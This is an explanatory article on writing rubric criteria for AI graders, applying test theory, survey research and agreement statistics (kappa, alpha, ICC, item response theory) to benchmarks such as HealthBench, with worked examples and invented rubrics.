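# Writing rubric questions for AI graders: lessons from psychometrics, survey research and checklist studies

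## How AI graders use rubrics, and what tests, surveys and checklists have in common with them

An AI grader is a language model that scores another system's answer using a rubric, which is the full list of written criteria for a task. Researchers also call it an LLM judge or an autorater. Developers use AI graders for open-ended tasks, such as medical advice or essay writing, where no answer key exists and marking by human experts is slow and expensive. Each criterion is an ordinary sentence, so rewording it can change the score of the same answer. Test designers, survey researchers and clinical assessors have studied this problem in human respondents and raters for decades.

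### From a prompt to a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, illustrates the usual procedure. It is a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, for conversations about health. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation.

In HealthBench, the prompt is a conversation ending in a user's message, which the model under test answers. In a separate request for each criterion, the grader (GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's own set-up) receives the conversation, the answer and the criterion, and judges whether the criterion is met. Each criterion carries a weight between −10 and 10 points (Shi, Yang and colleagues, *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection*, 2026), positive for content an answer should include and negative for content it should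 leave out. In *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), which applied HealthBench rubrics to Google's AI-written search summaries, 12,218 of the 41,180 criteria described content to avoid.

The scoring program adds up the weights of the criteria that the answer met and divides by the largest total it could have earned:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_{k:\,w_k>0} w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $v_k$ is 1 if the verdict is "met" and 0 if it is not. Penalties enter only the numerator, so a poor answer can score below zero. The overall score is the average across conversations, limited to the range 0 to 1.

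Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a public reimplementation of the benchmark, gives a worked example in which a woman with type 2 diabetes who is afraid of needles asks what she should know before starting insulin. Four criteria carry positive weights: explaining why insulin is needed (5), giving safety monitoring instructions (7), addressing the fear of needles (6) and recommending a healthcare provider's advice on dosing (4). Two carry penalties, for fabricated clinical information (−8) and for an overly complex explanation (−2). The sample answer meets all four positive criteria and incurs neither penalty, so it earns 22 of 22 points. If the grader had decided that the answer's remark about fine modern needles did not address the woman's fear, the score would have dropped to 16 of 22, or 0.73. With so few criteria per answer, one disputed judgment changes the score a lot.

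The choice of grader can also matter. Inspect Evals grades with GPT-4o-mini, a cheaper model than GPT-4.1. In its rerun of the full benchmark, GPT-4o scored 0.32, the same as in OpenAI's paper, but GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.22 rather than the paper's 0.16. Both models wrote new answers for the rerun, so the change of grader may not explain the whole difference.

OpenAI checked its grader, GPT-4.1, against physicians, who gave 60,896 verdicts on 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across many conversations. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases, according to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026). GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians roughly as well as they agreed with each other. The check did not cover the criteria that physicians wrote for a single conversation, which make up most of the rubric.

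Developers use rubric scores to compare models. In a chart of its 2024 and 2025 models, OpenAI reported HealthBench scores of 32.0% for GPT-4o and 59.8% for o3. Developers also use rubric scores as the reward in training, so a badly worded criterion can shape a model's behaviour as well as its ranking. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) reviews the use of rubrics in this kind of training.

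### Three human traditions

Educational testing is the oldest of the three and gave the rubric its name and form. In *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) distinguish holistic rubrics, which yield one overall judgement, from analytic rubrics, which score several dimensions separately, and atomic rubrics, which reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no proposition. They class HealthBench as atomic. Test designers give the same items to many examinees and study the responses to learn which items are hard and which separate strong examinees from weak ones (the subject of item response theory). They also know that adding items of the same quality makes a test more reliable. In an example from Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, reliability rises from 0.80 with 50 items to 0.89 with 100 and 0.94 with 200. When examinees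 write essays, their scores also depend on the human rater, because some raters are stricter than others.

Decades of experiments have shown survey designers that small changes in a question's wording or order alter the answers. For example, people respond differently when asked whether the government should "forbid" cigarette advertising on television than when asked whether it should "allow" it. Opinion questions are more prone to such effects than factual ones. Respondents also take shortcuts by settling for an option that seems good enough, which survey researchers call satisficing. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) applied these ideas to people who label data for machine learning. They had 917 people label 3,000 tweets for hate speech and offensive language, and randomly assigned each person to one of five screen layouts. The definitions were the same in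 every layout, but the share of hate-speech labels ranged from 26.8% to 33.5%.

Observational checklists come from settings where an assessor watches somebody perform. The best-known example in medicine is the objective structured clinical examination, which Harden and Gleeson described in 1979. Students move through a series of stations, and at each one an examiner watches them carry out a task, such as taking a history, and typically ticks off the required actions. This ties the score to things an observer can see, but the format does not specify how many ticks make a competent performance. A weighted sum like HealthBench's sets no minimum. Zheng and colleagues do set one, citing the clinical examination as a precedent. Their benchmark attaches 30 unweighted yes-or-no criteria to each case and gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than ten. They took the threshold from answers written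 by physicians, which met 10.19 criteria on average, so a list of everything desirable can evidently include far more than practising doctors put in a reply.

### Two ways to map them onto AI grading

Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, compares AI grading to an exam. The answer is the examinee, the rubric is the test, and the grader is the scorer. When scores are averaged over many prompts, the examinee is instead the system that wrote the answers. The other comparison is to a survey, with the grader as the respondent and the criterion as the question. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) take this view in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, writing that prompting a language model "closely resembles administering a survey".

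| AI grading | Seen as a test | Seen as a survey |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, or the system behind it | Examinee | What the question is about |
| Criterion | Item | Question |
| Grader | Rater | Respondent |
| Problems it brings into view | Criteria that are too easy, uninformative or redundant; strict or inconsistent graders | Ambiguous, leading, negated or bundled wording |

Treating a rubric criterion as a test item requires many graded answers. A criterion that every answer meets doesn't help a developer tell which system is better, but nobody can see that from its wording alone. Treating the criterion as a survey question works with a single answer, because a developer can keep the answer fixed, change the question and see whether the grader's verdict changes. Clinical checklists fit both comparisons, because the examiner rates the student and also answers a list of written questions.

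Reiter and colleagues tested the survey mapping on the tweets that Kern and colleagues had used. Seven language models labelled the tweets three times under each of 12 task designs. The designs varied the order of the two labels, whether tweets came one at a time or in batches of six, and whether the model also had to state its confidence. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, the median agreement was 0.91 between repeated runs of one design and 0.76 between designs. Agreement with the majority of human labellers was 0.54. Switching to batches cut the share of tweets labelled offensive by 5.9 percentage points. Across designs, the models' estimates had a standard deviation of about 5.7 points, compared with roughly 3 points for people across the five screen layouts.

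The definitions stayed constant, so those shifts came from the format of the task. The experiment therefore supports the survey mapping in general, but it didn't measure the effect of rewording. Similar effects can also have different causes. Human respondents get tired and want to finish, and a language model's errors need not arise the same way. Survey research suggests possible causes of error, but only experiments on AI graders can show which of them matter.

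### Reliability and validity

Classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, splits an observed score into two parts:

$$X = T + E$$

$X$ is the score from one round of grading, $T$ is the true score and $E$ is the error in that round. The theory defines the true score as the average that $X$ would approach over endless repetitions, so the errors average out to zero. Across a set of answers the variances add up, and reliability is the share that belongs to the true scores:

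$$\text{reliability} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(X)} = \frac{\operatorname{Var}(T)}{\operatorname{Var}(T) + \operatorname{Var}(E)}$$

With a reliability of 0.7, in the reading of *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026), 70% of the variance reflects true differences in quality and 30% is measurement error. This reading is somewhat generous. Any mistake that the grader repeats in every round is part of the long-run average, and therefore part of $T$. It helps to divide the true score into actual quality $Q$ and a constant bias $B$:

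$$X = Q + B + E$$

Repeated grading reduces $E$ but not $B$. Stanford AIMS Lab gives the example of a thermometer that always reads two degrees too high, which is reliable but wrong. If $B$ is the same for all answers, it affects which answers reach a pass mark but not how they rank. If $B$ depends on a feature of the answer, such as length, it also distorts the ranking.

Validity is the extent to which a score supports the conclusion that people draw from it. In *AI Measurement Science*, Truong and Koyejo (2026) describe it as whether an evaluation measures the construct it claims to measure. A construct is a quality that can't be observed directly, such as mathematical reasoning. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) argues that a claim needs stronger justification the further it is from what was measured. For example, a HealthBench score supports the claim that a model's answers meet many physician-written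 criteria, but the claim that the model is safe for patients needs much more justification.

Several recent studies have found AI graders to be consistent but wrong. Zhu built short science answers from known elements, so the correct verdict on every criterion was known, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade them. The model accepted 10.4% of the elements that were absent and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. Because these errors mostly raised scores, they did not cancel out when the verdicts were summed, and the grader gave each answer almost half a point too much out of ten on average. A standard reliability coefficient did not reveal this, because it was 0.52 for both the grader's verdicts and the error-free ones. The coefficient also depends on the set of answers being graded. In simulations where the grader's error rate was held constant, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how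 much the answers differed in quality.

Essay grading shows the same pattern. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of essay scoring, found that the AI graders were "precise about scores that are wrong in a judge-specific direction". Subtracting each grader's average strictness narrowed the gap to the study's benchmark but did not close it. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) had 21 models choose the better of two answers. Two of the models, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 but were severely biased by the position of the answers. A grader that always picked the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. A grader can also be stable because it misses changes that matter. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), graders that held steady under irrelevant changes had an invariance of 0.945 but a sensitivity of only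 0.319 to changes in the quality being tested.

When the bias is in the question, a better grader doesn't remove it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a grader meant to count false assertions by a team of AI agents. The scoring rule counted any statement incompatible with the facts, including an agent's report of a teammate's mistake. The same error appeared when the rule was applied to labels from three capable graders, and their agreement would have looked like confirmation that the count was correct.

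### A rubric with faults

Suppose a parent tells a chatbot that their two-month-old has a fever of 38.5°C and asks what to do. At that age a fever needs prompt medical assessment, because it may be the only early sign of a serious infection. The following rubric, invented for illustration, has 20 points.

| | Criterion | Points | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Gives appropriate advice about urgency" | 5 | Vague |
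| 2 | "Rightly avoids unsafe reassurance" | 3 | Leading and negated |
| 3 | "Asks how the temperature was taken and whether the baby is feeding" | 4 | Bundled |
| 4 | "Tells the parent to seek care now" | 4 | Redundant with 5 |
| 5 | "Directs the family to urgent medical help" | 4 | Redundant with 4 |

A model's reply is that the parent should take the baby to an emergency department at once, and it includes no questions. If a grader marks criterion 3 as not met and the other four as met, the reply gets 16 of 20 points, or 0.80.

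A busy physician might write any of these five criteria. A survey designer could find the faults in criteria 1, 2 and 3 by reading each one on its own. To notice that criteria 4 and 5 overlap, someone would have to read them together or, as a test designer might, look at a few hundred graded answers and find that nearly all of them meet both criteria or neither.

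## Measuring agreement between graders

Criterion 1 in the fever rubric, "Gives appropriate advice about urgency", leaves each grader to decide what is appropriate, so two graders may grade the same reply differently. Researchers measure such inconsistency by running one grader several times on the same answers, comparing different graders, or comparing a grader with human labels. High agreement on one of these measures doesn't guarantee high agreement on the others.

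*SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) reports all three comparisons for a benchmark of coding agents, in which an AI grader applies yes-or-no criteria written by software engineers. It measures agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

| Comparison | Graders | Judgments | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader, five runs | Opus 4.5 | 510 | 0.983 (mean) |
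| Two graders | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | 1,306 | 0.739 |
| | Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,306 | 0.746 |
| | GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,306 | 0.837 |
| Grader and humans | Gemini 3 Pro | 200 | 0.78 |
| | GPT-5 | 200 | 0.84 |
| | Opus 4.5 | 200 | 0.88 |

Repeating a run almost never changed a verdict, but replacing the grader often did. If about half the verdicts were "met", a kappa of 0.74 would mean that two graders disagreed on 13% of verdicts. An answer to one of the benchmark's codebase questions passes only if it meets every criterion, and each question has 10.5 criteria on average, so one disagreement can decide the result. Raghavendra and colleagues advise developers to use the same version of the grader when they compare scores.

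The graders seem to agree with people at least as well as with each other, but the table can't establish this because the model versions and samples differ between the comparisons. The conditions were also favourable, since three experts had reviewed the criteria and the team had dropped any that two experts marked as invalid, over-prescriptive or ambiguous.

The contrast is sharper on HealthBench. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google grade a sample of HealthBench answers. Repeat runs of the same model differed on 0% to 8.6% of verdicts, depending on the model, but agreement among the five models was only 0.375 on Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as kappa.

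### Cohen's kappa and the base-rate problem

Raw percentages make graders look good when nearly all verdicts are the same. Two graders who each marked 90% of answers "met" at random would agree 82% of the time. Jacob Cohen introduced kappa in 1960 to correct for this. If the first grader marks a share $a$ of answers "met" and the second a share $b$, the agreement expected by chance is

$$p_e = ab + (1-a)(1-b)$$

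Kappa divides the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible, where $p_o$ is the observed agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose two graders judge 100 answers. They agree that 85 are "met" and 5 are "not met", and they split on the other 10, five in each direction. Each grader has marked 90 answers "met", so $p_e$ is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. If they instead agree that 45 are "met" and 45 are "not met", and split on the other 10 in the same way, agreement is still 90%, but $p_e$ falls to 0.50 and kappa rises to 0.80.

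Feinstein and Cicchetti described this paradox of high agreement and low kappa in the *Journal of Clinical Epidemiology* in 1990. In a companion paper, they suggested reporting agreement separately for positive and negative verdicts. Agreement on "not met" is twice the number of cases that both graders marked "not met", divided by the total number of "not met" verdicts from both graders. Other statisticians changed the chance correction. The prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) fixes chance agreement at 50%, so PABAK equals $2p_o - 1$. Gwet's AC1 sets chance agreement at $2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the average share of "met" verdicts. This correction shrinks as verdicts become more lopsided.

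The table shows these measures for both examples and for a third, in which one grader marks 90 of 100 answers "met" and the other marks all 100 "met" without reading them. Raw agreement is 90% in every column.

| | Mostly "met" | Evenly divided | One grader always "met" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| AC1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Agreement on "met" | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
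| Agreement on "not met" | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0 |

Researchers who study AI graders disagree about which measure to use. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports raw agreement, PABAK and AC1 but not kappa, because its validation sets were lopsided by design. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes cases where AI graders had high raw agreement but chance-corrected agreement near or below zero, and concludes that raw agreement can badly overstate consistency. A low kappa on a lopsided sample may mean that the graders can't recognise a failure, or only that the sample contained too few failures to tell. PABAK and AC1 hide the first possibility, because on such a sample both are high even for a grader that never finds fault. Agreement on the rarer verdict is more informative, especially for safety criteria, where the rare failures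 are what developers most need to find.

### More graders and finer scales

Cohen's kappa compares two graders at a time. Krippendorff's alpha accommodates any number of them, even if some verdicts are missing:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement between pairs of verdicts on the same answer, and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected if all the verdicts were shuffled among the answers. For yes-or-no verdicts, alpha is nearly identical to Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected coefficient for several graders. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) gives the difference as about 0.001 for three graders, 100 answers and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.6. Alpha therefore has the same base-rate problem, and is 0.45 for the "mostly met" example.

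On a graded scale, alpha can give small disagreements less weight than large ones. In *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025), AI graders matched human ratings exactly in up to 79% of cases. Alpha was between 0.35 and 0.42 when every mismatch counted equally, and between 0.49 and 0.60 when the calculation accounted for the order of the ratings, so many of the mismatches were evidently small.

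For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of score variance that comes from differences between the answers. In the version for a single grader drawn from a larger pool, known as ICC(2,1), it is

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{graders}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

The grader term represents differences in severity, which an ordinary correlation misses. Suppose one grader's scores are always exactly two points below another's, and the answers have a standard deviation of two points. The ordinary correlation is 1, but the intraclass correlation is 4 / (4 + 2 + 0), or 0.67. ICC(2,k) gives the reliability of the average of $k$ graders. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, uses both ICC(2,1) and ICC(2,k) to describe its human reviewers. The first measures the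 reliability of the single reviewer an AI grader would replace, and the second measures the reliability of the pooled grade the researchers test the AI grader against.

### Dividing up the variance

Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in 1972, extends this calculation to several sources of variation at once. In AI grading, these can include the system that wrote the answers, the prompt, the criterion and the grader, and they can interact with each other. For example, a grader that gives higher scores to one system's style creates an interaction between system and grader. Equal strictness with every system creates no such interaction and cancels out when developers compare systems.

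A researcher first estimates the size of each component from a set of graded answers. The second step is to work out how reliable other designs would be. If every system answers the same $n_p$ prompts and the same $n_g$ graders score all the answers, the reliability of a comparison between systems is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{sp}}{n_p} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{sg}}{n_g} + \dfrac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_p n_g}}$$

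Here $\sigma^2_s$ is the variance between systems, $\sigma^2_{sp}$ and $\sigma^2_{sg}$ are the variances from the interactions of system with prompt and with grader, and $\sigma^2_e$ is the remaining variance. With invented values of 1, 20, 0.5 and 30 for these terms, 100 prompts and one grader give a reliability of 0.50. Doubling the prompts raises it to 0.57, while doubling the graders raises it to 0.63 for the same number of gradings. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the general point that adding items does not solve rater disagreement.

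A benchmark's design limits which sources of variation in scores a researcher can separate. Most HealthBench criteria apply to only one conversation each, so a researcher cannot tell whether a low score reflects a hard conversation or a demanding criterion. The consensus criteria recur across conversations, so a researcher can use them to separate the two.

### How much physicians disagree

Borgohain and Mariathas used those criteria to investigate why physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Because 77.0% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", chance alone would produce agreement of about 65%, so their actual agreement of 77.5% gives a kappa of only about 0.36. That is close to the alpha of 0.375 that Han and Kim found among AI graders on their own HealthBench sample.

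Lenient and strict physicians explained little of the disagreement. Excluding the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variance in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. The other 81.8% was specific to individual cases. Borgohain and Mariathas interpret this remainder as noise in judgment. But their model has no term for the answer, so the remainder must also include real differences between answers that meet a criterion and answers that don't.

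They then looked at what makes graders disagree on a case. The criterion explained between 3.6% and 6.9% of the variance in disagreement, depending on the model, and no two medical specialties differed significantly in their disagreement rates. Missing information mattered more. A separate group of physicians had tagged some conversations by type of uncertainty, and the disagreement rate was 28.0% where context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, 13.4% where the only uncertainty was medical, and 13.2% where there was none. Physicians evidently could agree on whether an answer handled an open medical question well if they knew enough about the patient.

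Supplying that context would help only a little, because the tags explained about 3% of the variation in disagreement. Much of the rest may come from individual physicians grading inconsistently. The study couldn't measure this, since no physician graded the same case twice and 94.1% of cases had only two graders. Borgohain and Mariathas point to a study of breast biopsies in which pathologists repeated their own diagnosis in only 53% of cases of atypia, a borderline finding.

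Disagreement among physicians limits how well an AI grader can match them. When two physicians disagree, any verdict matches only one of them. If every case had two physicians, the best possible grader would match an individual physician's verdict about 89% of the time (100% minus half of the 22.5% of cases where they disagree). Physicians match each other 77.5% of the time, so a grader that matches them that often can still improve.

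Borgohain and Mariathas argue that physician disagreement limits how well GPT-4.1 can score as a grader. Its macro F1, the average of the separate agreement figures for "met" and "not met", was 0.709. But a grader that matched both physicians when they agreed and one of them when they disagreed would score about 0.84 over all verdicts pooled. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that GPT-4.1 was some way short of the limit.

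Han and Kim removed this ceiling by excluding ties between physicians, but this left out the most contentious answers. A unanimous verdict can also be wrong, and a grader that answers correctly then has lower measured agreement. When a criterion has several valid readings, people who must choose one verdict may settle on a different reading from the AI grader. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* examines how this distorts measured agreement.

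### Why a panel is worth less than its size

If one grader is unreliable, an obvious remedy is to average several. Suppose that 60% of the variance in one grader's scores comes from true scores and 40% from error, so its reliability is 0.60. Averaging three such graders leaves the 60 as it was and cuts the error to a third, about 13.3. Reliability rises to 60 / 73.3, or 0.82. The general rule for $k$ graders, each with reliability $\rho$, is the Spearman–Brown formula, which also describes the benefit of a longer test:

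$$\rho_k = \frac{k\rho}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

The formula holds only if the graders' errors are independent. AI graders often make the same mistakes, perhaps because developers train them on similar text in similar ways. Suppose 40 of the 60 points of "true" variance come from actual quality and 20 from a bias that all the graders share, such as a preference for longer answers. The formula still gives 0.82 for three graders, which correctly describes how repeatable their average is. But quality accounts for only 40 / 73.3, or 55%, of the variance in that average. Adding more graders with the same bias can't raise that share above 40 / 60, or 67%.

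Researchers can estimate the loss by checking verdicts against known answers and calculating how strongly the graders' errors correlate. With $n$ graders and an average error correlation of $\bar{r}$, the panel is worth this many independent graders:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\bar{r}}$$

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the average correlation between graders was 0.391, which made the nine graders equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, or 5.1%. Independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of product labelling, found that 21 graders were equivalent to about 2.6 independent ones. At its average correlation of 0.36, a panel of any size would be equivalent to at most 2.8.

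Choosing more varied graders helps somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 between graders from the same model family and at 0.34 between families, and the panel did better than any of its members. But in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten graders were equivalent to only 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. A weak member can also cancel the benefit of using a panel. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested three graders on chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74 with the human consensus, about the same as the best grader alone (0.75). The other two had kappas of 0.56 and 0.68.

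*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compared agreement among AI graders, among human raters, and between the two groups. Five models and three human raters scored 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

| Criterion | AI with AI | Human with human | AI with human |
|---|---|---|---|
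| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.357 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.364 | 0.239 |
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.474 | 0.418 |

If AI graders and people were responding to the same qualities, the last column would be close to the other two. For task quality, which raters could check against explicit constraints, it reached 88% of the human level. For the other two criteria, which Mukherjee and colleagues class as subjective, it reached only 58% and 66%. The graders agreed with each other as much as people did, but partly about something else. (Han and Kim likewise found that rewriting contested criteria could raise agreement among AI graders without a detectable gain in agreement with people.)

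Mukherjee and colleagues also used results from panels of one to five graders to estimate how an unlimited panel would perform. When their results are converted to correlations with the average of two human raters, the unlimited panel's correlation is about 0.40 for linguistic acceptability, compared with 0.43 for a third human. For hallucinations, the correlations are 0.43 and 0.44. A large panel would therefore agree with the two humans almost as well as a third human does. The evidence is narrower than the number of languages suggests, because only one criterion could be checked and the gap between AI–AI and AI–human agreement almost disappeared in Telugu.

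### Reporting agreement

Rao and Callison-Burch examined how 24 papers on AI graders reported agreement, and found that the papers often left out information needed to interpret it. Some of the statistics were also redundant. For yes-or-no verdicts, the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall (tau-b) correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient are all equal, so reporting several of them adds no evidence. Cohen's kappa does add information, because it equals phi when the grader and the human mark the same share of answers "met" and moves closer to zero as those shares diverge.

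Neither coefficient shows whether a grader errs more often by passing answers or by failing them. A grader that wrongly passes 15 answers and wrongly fails 5 has the same kappa as one that does the reverse. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend publishing the full two-by-two table of grader and human verdicts, or at least precision and recall, alongside raw agreement and kappa.

They also ask authors to state how they combined the criteria. In their example, a common criterion has a kappa of 0.9 and a rare one has 0.2. Pooling all the verdicts gives about 0.85, because the common criterion dominates, while averaging the two criteria gives 0.55. A pooled figure can therefore hide poor agreement on one criterion. When every human verdict on a criterion is the same, the correlations are undefined, and authors should report the counts instead of dropping the criterion without saying so.

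Some graders may also answer "cannot assess". Leaving those cases out measures agreement only on the cases the grader judged, so a kappa of 0.7 with 5% of cases missing is not comparable to 0.7 with 40% missing. Counting them as "not met" hides the difference between a failed criterion and an unclear one. Because one misreading of an answer can affect the verdicts on several criteria, resampling individual verdicts makes confidence intervals too narrow. Resampling whole answers avoids this problem.

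The two-by-two table can also be used to correct the score. Suppose a grader marks 70% of answers "met", and a human-labelled sample shows that it correctly identifies 95% of the answers that meet the criterion (its sensitivity) and 80% of those that don't (its specificity). The corrected share is (0.70 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1), or 67%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* proposes a correction for these two error rates, with confidence intervals that account for the limited number of human labels. The accuracy of the correction depends on how closely the labelled sample resembles the answers being scored. If a new model writes in a style that the grader tends to misread, the old error rates no longer apply.

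## Item response theory: difficult criteria, informative criteria and strict graders

A low score can come from a weak answer, a demanding criterion or a strict grader, and agreement statistics don't show which of these is responsible. Item response theory, which test designers have developed since the 1950s, uses the pattern of verdicts to estimate each influence separately. It also shows which criteria help distinguish good answers from bad ones, and which a developer could drop with little loss.

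### Difficulty and discrimination

The two-parameter logistic model gives the probability $P$ that an answer meets a criterion:

$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

Here $\theta$ (theta) is the quality of the answer, or of the system that wrote it if a developer is comparing systems. Nobody can observe $\theta$ directly, so researchers infer it from the verdicts, usually on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The criterion's difficulty, $b$, is the value of $\theta$ at which an answer has an even chance of meeting the criterion. The discrimination, $a$, describes how steeply that chance rises with quality around $b$.

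The table shows the chance of meeting three invented criteria for a weak, an average and a good answer.

| Criterion | $a$ | $b$ | $\theta = -1$ | $\theta = 0$ | $\theta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 2 | 0 | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Blunt | 0.5 | 0 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
| Very hard | 2 | 3 | 0.03% | 0.2% | 1.8% |

In the fever rubric, "Tells the parent to seek care now" would probably have low difficulty, because most chatbots give that advice. "Gives appropriate advice about urgency" may have low discrimination, because its verdicts depend partly on how the grader reads "appropriate". *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), an educational dataset, lists ambiguous wording, guessing and irrelevant complexity among the common causes of low discrimination.

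To estimate these values, a program searches for the qualities, difficulties and discriminations that make the observed verdicts most probable. A criterion gets a steep slope if answers that do well on the rest of the rubric are much more likely to meet it than answers that do badly. This takes many graded answers, and reading the criterion's wording is a poor substitute for them. In *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026), 42 language models predicted the discrimination of reading-comprehension questions from their text, but the predictions were unreliable. Having the models answer the questions and analysing their responses worked better, though the rank correlation with the values estimated from people's answers was only 0.23.

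A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every criterion the same slope, so the number of criteria met captures all the information the verdicts contain about quality. If slopes differ, each criterion counts in proportion to its slope, or discrimination. These weights are different from the points in a rubric like HealthBench's. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) notes that points express how much a criterion should count, whereas discrimination concerns how much information its verdict provides.

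### Item information

A verdict is most useful for measuring quality when a small change in quality would noticeably change its probability. The slope of the curve is $aP(1-P)$, and the variance of a yes-or-no verdict is $P(1-P)$. Item information is the squared slope divided by the variance:

$$I(\theta) = \frac{[aP(1-P)]^2}{P(1-P)} = a^2P(1-P)$$

For an average answer ($\theta = 0$), the three criteria in the table give:

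- Sharp: 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.00
- Blunt: 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.06
- Very hard: 4 × 0.0025 × 0.9975 = 0.01

One sharp criterion therefore gives as much information as sixteen blunt ones, or about a hundred very hard ones. But the very hard criterion is useful for exceptional answers. At $\theta = 3$ its information is 1.00, while that of the sharp criterion is only 0.01. So a rubric that separates small models well may be nearly useless for comparing the best models.

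The information from separate criteria adds up, and the standard error of the quality estimate is one divided by the square root of the total. For an average answer, the standard error is 0.32 with ten sharp criteria and 1.26 with ten blunt ones. A standard error of 1.26 is larger than the standard deviation of quality across all the answers. Adding the information assumes local independence, meaning that among answers of equal quality, meeting one criterion doesn't make an answer more likely to meet another. Overlapping criteria violate this assumption.

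### Criteria that better answers fail

If $a$ is negative, the curve slopes downwards and better answers are less likely to meet the criterion. One possible cause is a scoring mistake, such as recording "met" as a success when the criterion describes content to avoid. The criterion may also reward a fault. For example, "Gives one clear diagnosis" would have a negative slope on an uncertain case if the better answers listed several possibilities.

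Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used this pattern to find wrong answer keys. They collected the responses of 114 models to 20,986 multiple-choice items from seven benchmarks and fitted a four-parameter model:

$$P = c + \frac{d - c}{1 + e^{-a(\theta - b)}}$$

The floor $c$ allows for guessing. In AI grading, a floor could also come from a grader that accepts content that isn't there, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did in Zhu's experiment. The ceiling $d$ is the chance that an extremely strong model gives the answer marked as correct. Land and Bikel fitted each item twice, with ceilings of 1 and 0. When the ceiling of 0 fitted better, stronger models were less likely to give the answer marked as correct.

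Leaving aside subjective items, 95% of the 200 most suspicious ones had a wrong label. One answer marked as correct was that women are expected to take the lead in business meetings in Japan. Other suspicious items had no single best answer. GPT-5.4 produced the reference for this check by combining the judgments of several strong models, so an error that strong models share could have made the method look more accurate than it is. A developer could look for the same pattern in rubric verdicts if the software allows negative slopes.

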